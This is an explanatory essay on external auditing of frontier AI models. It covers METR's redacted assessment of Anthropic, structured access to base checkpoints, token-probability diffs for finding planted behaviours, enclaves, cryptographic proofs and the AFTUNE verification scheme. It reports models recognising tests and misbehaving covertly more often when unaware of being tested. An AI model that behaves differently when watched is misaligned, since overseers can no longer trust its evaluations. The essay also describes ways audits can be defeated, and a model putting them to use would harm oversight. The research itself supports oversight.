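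*Evaluation Awareness*, from IAPS, likewise found that Apollo Research, METR and CAISI lacked the time and model access to test rigorously. Apollo and METR call for deeper assessments that they would carry out themselves, so they have some interest in the conclusion, though METR accepts no payment for this work.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

Evaluators can learn a lot from deep access without being able to show the public what they learned. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) asks how to ensure that the access promised by companies produces useful results. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best example so far of both the benefits and the problem.

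METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. They held about 15 interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes measurements of pretraining and RL, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. This was mostly outside-the-box access, but such records are more useful than a base checkpoint for studying the pace of research.

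METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

The published evidence supports a speed-up, but its size is uncertain. Scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

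METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the public can't see a majority of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redactions covered key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

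Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The missing evidence therefore might not remove the doubts about the published figures.

METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR could form this view because it had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data, and Anthropic let it publish the conclusion.

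This kind of access can therefore affect public debate even when the public can't check the evidence. NPR reported that METR's findings had raised concerns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI autonomously builds more powerful AI, and that some people in the field were calling for regulation against it. Those people had to rely on METR's judgement because other researchers couldn't reproduce its conclusion.

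Anthropic also influenced what METR could investigate. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so a promise not to redact unfavourable findings would not have helped.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on developers for access, and it acknowledges that criticising their redactions could affect whether it gets access again. Even an evaluator that refuses a company's money to protect its independence needs the company's cooperation to examine unpublished checkpoints or training records.

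## How could auditors use a checkpoint that never leaves the developer?

An auditor can compare a model with an unpublished checkpoint without receiving a copy of it. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, runs the auditor's tests there and sends back the results. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) describes this kind of arrangement, in which people can use or study an AI system only through a controlled channel. The controls are meant to prevent harmful use and to stop users from getting around them by altering or copying the model.

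An early example was GPT-3, which researchers could query through OpenAI's interface but could not download. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests two further kinds of access that matter for audits. Developers could offer checkpoints from earlier stages of training, so that outsiders can study how a model's abilities and behaviour developed. Researchers could also submit code for the developer to run on the model and get back only the results, as some medical researchers do with health records they never see.

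Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to work out what such an interface should offer. Seven of the 12 said that lack of access could determine whether they pursued a project at all. The paper's list of access types includes "training snapshots" (versions from different stages of training) and "model families" (related models that differ in one respect, such as size or amount of fine-tuning). A base model and its chat version could form such a family.

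Bucknall and Trager recommend that research interfaces offer model families and keep old versions available after new releases. They leave out training snapshots. They also leave out weights and activations, because these are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature in 2023. The argument about immature methods is weaker now, because auditors can find many planted behaviours by comparing activations.

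### How much access does each comparison need?

The access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor compares. In every row below, both checkpoints can stay on the developer's servers.

| What the auditor compares | Least access needed to both versions | What has to leave the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | An interface that returns text | The answers |
| Token probabilities | An interface that returns probabilities, or one that makes the comparison itself | The probabilities, or a list of the tokens that changed most |
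| Activations | Permission to run code on both models while they read the same text | Results such as a probe's scores or a list of decoded words |
| Weight difference | Permission to run code on both sets of weights | Summary figures, such as the rank-one energy |

The last two rows usually count as white-box access, but the auditor needn't see the raw numbers. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can train a probe on activations without viewing them, or switch off part of a model without knowing its original values. The researchers they interviewed disagreed about how much an interface could hide. One thought it could show which parts of a model matter for a behaviour while hiding the numbers. Another argued that it would inevitably reveal the number and size of the model's components.

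Developers have good reason to keep raw activations in-house because, according to Bucknall and Trager, someone with comprehensive access to them could closely approximate the weights.

The raw weight difference is even more revealing if the final model is public. Anyone could subtract it from the public weights and obtain the base exactly:

W(base) = W(final) − ΔW

If OpenAI gave an auditor the full weight difference between gpt-oss-120b and its base checkpoint, the auditor could recover the base checkpoint by subtracting the difference from the public weights. If the final model is closed, the auditor can't recover either set of weights from the difference alone, but the difference still contains every change that post-training made.

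### An interface that returns only the difference

Token probabilities offer a lot for the access they require, since several groups have found them at least as useful as activations for detecting planted behaviour. Suppose a developer builds an interface that runs the base and final models on the auditor's text and returns one number for each possible next token:

difference = log p(token, final model) − log p(token, base)

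The auditor submits "For a small firm, the best accounting software is". The base gives one product's name a probability of 0.2%, and the final model gives it 4%. The interface returns log(4 / 0.2) = log 20, or about 3.0. If few other tokens have changed as much, the name appears near the top of the list, even if the auditor had no reason to suspect that product.

The auditor still doesn't know how often the final model recommends the product, because a rise from one in a million to one in 50,000 would also give 3.0. To find out, the auditor needs the final model's own probability, which is 4% here. Dividing that by 20 also gives the base's probability, 0.2%. The interface therefore hides the base's predictions only from people who can't get the final model's. For a common token, the auditor can estimate the final model's probability by sampling, since a token with a probability of 4% should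 appear about 40 times in 1,000 answers.

The interface would be good at showing which words post-training makes more likely in ordinary text. It wouldn't show which stage of post-training caused a change unless the developer added intermediate checkpoints, and it would miss a backdoor whose trigger wasn't in the auditor's text. The auditor should be able to run both models with and without the chat template, which may not have appeared in the base model's training data.

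#### What the interface might leak

Summing the differences over a document's tokens gives a membership inference score, which anyone with access could use to test whether the document was in the post-training data. To prevent this, the developer could refuse to score long texts that users supply, but auditors would then lose one of the best uses of a base checkpoint.

The differences can also reveal the model's width, which is the number of entries, *h*, in the vector from which the last layer computes its logits. That layer multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, so the logits can vary in only *h* independent directions, however many texts the model reads. Converting logits to log-probabilities adds one more direction. The difference between two such models can therefore vary in at most

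2h + 1

directions. For a width of 4,096, that is 8,193. Someone who collected 10,000 complete sets of differences could count the independent directions and estimate the width to within about a factor of two. Charnock and colleagues raise the same concern about ordinary log-probabilities, so the auditor may already be able to learn this from the final model.

A developer can reduce these leaks by doing more of the analysis itself. Diff Mining, for example, ends with a count of the tokens that post-training favours most. If the interface returned the raw differences at all 30,000 positions that the method reads by default, anyone could work out the width. The interface could instead run the whole method and return only the final counts, which would still give the auditor the list of suspicious words. But the auditor couldn't try a new method on the raw differences, and would have to trust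 that the developer ran the agreed one correctly.

### Building the interface

A basic research interface needs no new technology, and OpenAI has already let some researchers query GPT-4's base model through one. The unsettled questions are mostly about who gets access and on what terms. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research could judge each project, with the most sensitive access going only to trusted researchers. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) likewise recommends an independently mediated access programme and clear, stable model versions. Stable versions are essential for comparisons, because an auditor who repeats a test a month later must know that neither model has changed.

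Running an auditor's code is harder than answering prompts, because the code has to work on the real model, which the auditor can't inspect. Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal from OpenMined, a community that develops privacy tools, in which the auditor writes and tests the code on a mock version of the system and the developer then runs it on the real one. The developer should also check the output, because badly written or malicious code could copy activations into what looks like a table of results.

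None of this shows the auditor which model answered. A developer could connect the interface to a different checkpoint, by mistake or on purpose, and the results would look normal. Published hashes, secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs can each supply part of the missing evidence.

#### Hashes and enclaves

A hash published when pretraining ends would fix the base checkpoint's identity. But an auditor who can only query the checkpoint through an interface can't compute the file's hash, so something on the developer's side has to check the file against the published hash.

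A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, can let an auditor test the base checkpoint without the developer releasing it. The enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner can't look into or tamper with, as long as the hardware is sound. The chip signs a statement identifying the program running in the enclave, which the auditor could check. The program could load the base checkpoint, compare its hash with the published one, run the agreed test and send out only the result. This would keep the weights hidden from the auditor and prevent the developer from changing the test.

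The main difficulty is model size. Enclaves on ordinary processors are widely available, but they are slow and have too little memory for a large model. Enclaves on graphics processors are newer, and support for them varies. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, found that training a small image model entirely inside an enclave took 211 seconds instead of 7, about 31 times as long. An audit would mostly need to run models, which takes much less computation than training them, but it would need to run two. Charnock and colleagues think that enclaves and cryptographic proofs probably need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale. They also note that all parties to an enclave have to be online at the same time.

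#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a stated calculation on a committed checkpoint gave a stated result, without the auditor having to trust any hardware. But proofs for large models still take far too much computation. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 extra minutes per token for a model with 13 billion weights, which is many times smaller than frontier models. At that speed, proving one token from each of two such models on 1,000 prompts would take 30,000 minutes, or about three weeks of continuous computation.

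#### AFTUNE

Jin and colleagues' own system, AFTUNE, avoids most of this cost by checking only parts of a calculation. They designed it for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they can't see. It works as follows:

1. The company publishes the hash of the starting model.
2. During fine-tuning, it divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps. It saves the values that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the customer.
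3. After training, the customer picks some of the blocks at random.
4. An enclave on the company's servers loads only those blocks, checks the saved values against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results. The customer learns whether they match, but never receives the weights.

The company has to commit to the hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will check. Suppose that it cheats in 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten. Each check has about a 90% chance of missing the fraud, so the chance of catching it is

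1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If the company cheats in only one block, the chance of catching it falls to 1%. Customers can do better by checking the blocks where a particular fraud would have to occur. Jin and colleagues calculated the odds for Llama 3.1 8B if a tenth of the training samples were poisoned. Checking a random 20% of all blocks would catch the poisoning 36% of the time, while checking 10% of the blocks where data enters the model would catch it 98% of the time.

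For Qwen3-14B, the largest model in the main overhead comparison, AFTUNE added 11% to 28% to the training time, depending on block size. A developer might accept that for a final round of fine-tuning. Storage could be a bigger problem. The setting that used the least storage needed 179 gigabytes for 2,048 training samples, so a million samples would need about 87 terabytes if storage grew in proportion, and a frontier model would need much more.

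AFTUNE can also check the answers of a finished model, including a base model, which is closer to what an audit interface needs. Checking any one block should reveal whether the developer secretly used a completely different model, but if the developer changed only a few layers, the auditor would have to pick a block that contains one of them. Jin and colleagues also found that at the 16-bit precision that many companies use, normal rounding errors were large enough to hide deliberate tampering, so they recommend at least 32 bits. An auditor may therefore have to choose between a model that is easy to verify and one that runs exactly as the public uses it.

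AFTUNE has other gaps when the target is a developer's own post-training. It assumes that the customer supplied the training data and knows what is in it, whereas an auditor would have to get the data from the developer. It also assumes a fixed dataset, but in RL the model trains on answers it generates during training. The developer would have to record how the model produced those answers too, and an auditor would need a way to check them.

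### Is the base the real ancestor?

Even if an auditor knows which file is behind the interface, the deployed model may not descend from it. In the accounting software example, the true base gives the product a probability of 0.2% and the final model gives it 4%, a difference of 3.0 in log probability. If the developer instead supplies a checkpoint from late in post-training that already gives the product 4%, the difference is 0 and the comparison misses the preference. A valid hash and a working enclave wouldn't help, because they would show only that the comparison was run correctly on the file the developer supplied.

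Conversely, if the developer supplies the base of an older model, the auditor may mistake the effects of new pretraining data for effects of post-training. Bucknall and Trager describe a 2023 study whose researchers didn't compare OpenAI's GPT-3 with its instruction-tuned version, InstructGPT, because they couldn't tell whether the two had the same base. Leaving the comparison out was sensible, but OpenAI might have made it possible with one sentence saying whether they did.

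A simple test inside an enclave could catch gross errors by comparing the two sets of weights and returning only their cosine similarity, which reveals almost nothing else about them. Going by Altaf's figures, the value should be close to 1 for a true base and chat pair and close to zero for models from separate training runs. The test can't distinguish the base from a later checkpoint in the same run or from a sibling, so an uploader can still defeat an audit by supplying one of these as a misleading reference.

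If the developer published the file's hash before post-training began, the file can't be a later checkpoint that already includes some post-training. To rule out siblings as well, the auditor needs evidence that connects the base to the final model. A record like AFTUNE's would supply it, since each block begins with the weights that the previous one produced, but the developer has to make this record during training. For models that already exist, an auditor can use the similarity test and the developer's logs, but will have to take some of the ancestry on trust.

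### Published losses

A developer that won't provide any interface to its base checkpoints can still publish statistics about them, such as their losses on a fixed set of text. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

If the developer published each successive base model's loss on the same text, outsiders could estimate, without access to the models, how fast its pretraining was improving. So few numbers would reveal very little about any one model.

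Such figures are much less useful for auditing a particular model, because an average can hide a large change in a small subject. Suppose that 1% of the test text is about virology. One base has a loss of 2.0 on virology and 1.0 on everything else, for an average of 1.01. Its successor has a loss of 1.0 on both, so it predicts virology far better, but its average is only 0.01 lower. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the measurement, because they wouldn't have the models.

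Developers could make these statistics more informative by reporting separate losses for the base and final models on each subject. An auditor could choose the test text after the developer published hashes of both checkpoints, so that the developer couldn't pick text that made the model look good. The losses would show roughly what knowledge each model has, but the auditor would still have to trust the developer's calculations or have an enclave check them.

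Developers can reveal even less, for example by answering yes or no to an evaluator's question. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI told METR its findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an answer is useful to an evaluator who trusts the developer, but outsiders can't check it.

### How dangerous is each kind of access?

Developers and evaluators have lacked a shared account of the security risks of third-party access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to provide one in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and Google supported the project. Their matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route for the attack,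 which would be significantly harder without it. The table shows the parts of the matrix most relevant to comparing checkpoints.

| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from knowledge of the methods | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
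| Seeing training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative, and no row covers earlier checkpoints. Some of the ratings don't fit a base checkpoint well. Queries are rated high risk for bypassing safeguards because attackers can study how a model refuses, but a base has had little or no training to refuse. The theft rating seems to apply better, because a stolen base could save a competitor most of the cost of pretraining.

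Reading internals is rated high-risk mostly because someone could take the weights. An auditor whose code runs on the developer's servers and returns a few summary figures has much less opportunity to do that, so the risk is probably closer to that of sending queries, though the matrix has no separate row for this arrangement. None of the comparisons requires the ability to change a model's internals, which is the riskiest kind of access, but an auditor would need it to fine-tune or steer the model afterwards.

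According to Hurel and colleagues, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full model, including the weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Once Meta had sent out the weights, any recipient could copy them, so vetting the recipients was not enough to protect the model.

### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (May 2026), by Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI, argues that evaluators can no longer rely on outputs because models recognise tests. Part of its evidence comes from Apollo's joint project with OpenAI on the o3 model. Covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it. An auditor needs to edit the model's reasoning to run this experiment,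 and ordinary interfaces don't allow that.

Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview found signs of unspoken recognition in 6.5% of cases, while the model openly mentioned being tested in 0.8%. An evaluator who could read only the model's reasoning would have missed most instances of recognition.

Apollo Research therefore asks for access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer can intervene inside the model to suppress its recognition of tests, Apollo also wants evaluators to have an interface for doing so. Structured access suits this last request well, because the developer can let evaluators turn on the suppression without revealing the weights or the internal direction it relies on.

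The proposal asks that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. It doesn't ask for base checkpoints, but if a developer's safety team compared the final model with its base, outside evaluators could request the same comparison.

The switch would be particularly useful for comparing two versions of a model. If the new version misbehaves less than the old one, an auditor could suppress test recognition in both and see whether the difference remains. The developer should find the direction separately for each version. Heidari and colleagues found that the direction in Olmo 3's base checkpoint differed noticeably from those in later checkpoints, so a switch built for the final model might work poorly on the base.

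Apollo Research says this access is compatible with security but needs new infrastructure, such as isolated environments for sensitive tests. It leaves the technical details to later research, so the proposal is much stronger on why evaluators need the access than on how a developer could provide it safely.

### Security objections and their safeguards

Most of the safeguards below come from Hurel and colleagues or Charnock and colleagues. The last row covers an objection that auditors, rather than developers, might raise.

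| Objection | Proposed safeguard | How far it has come |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could copy the weights | Run all tests on the developer's servers, or in an enclave that blocks exports | Interfaces are routine. Enclaves for a whole frontier model appear to be untested |
| A user could train a copy on the outputs | Limit queries, look for suspicious patterns, and forbid it by contract | In use, though attackers with many accounts can get round the limits |
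| Probabilities could reveal the model's design | Return only counts or the largest differences | Easy to build, but apparently untested for a base and final model at frontier scale |
| The auditor's code could smuggle out data | Review the code and restrict the size and form of its output | Apparently untested for comparing frontier checkpoints |
| A thief could use an auditor's account | Hardware security keys, and accounts that expire automatically | Standard practice in other industries |
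| An auditor could reveal or reuse what it learns | Confidentiality agreements, screening and limited access to documents | In use, but hard to enforce once someone has learned a technique |
| The developer could supply the wrong checkpoint | An early hash, checks in an enclave, and a record of training | Hashes are ready. Jin and colleagues tested training records on models with up to 14 billion weights |

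Developers already use many of the safeguards against a careless or dishonest auditor when they share a helpful-only model. A developer could add a base checkpoint to an existing research interface under the same rules, and start by giving auditors text and a list of the tokens that changed most.

The safeguards against a dishonest developer are less mature. An evaluator who starts now will have to take the developer's word for which checkpoint is behind the interface and how the final model was derived from it. That may be enough for research or for an audit that mainly looks for honest mistakes, but it is much weaker for an audit meant to check whether the developer is telling the truth about how it trained the model.
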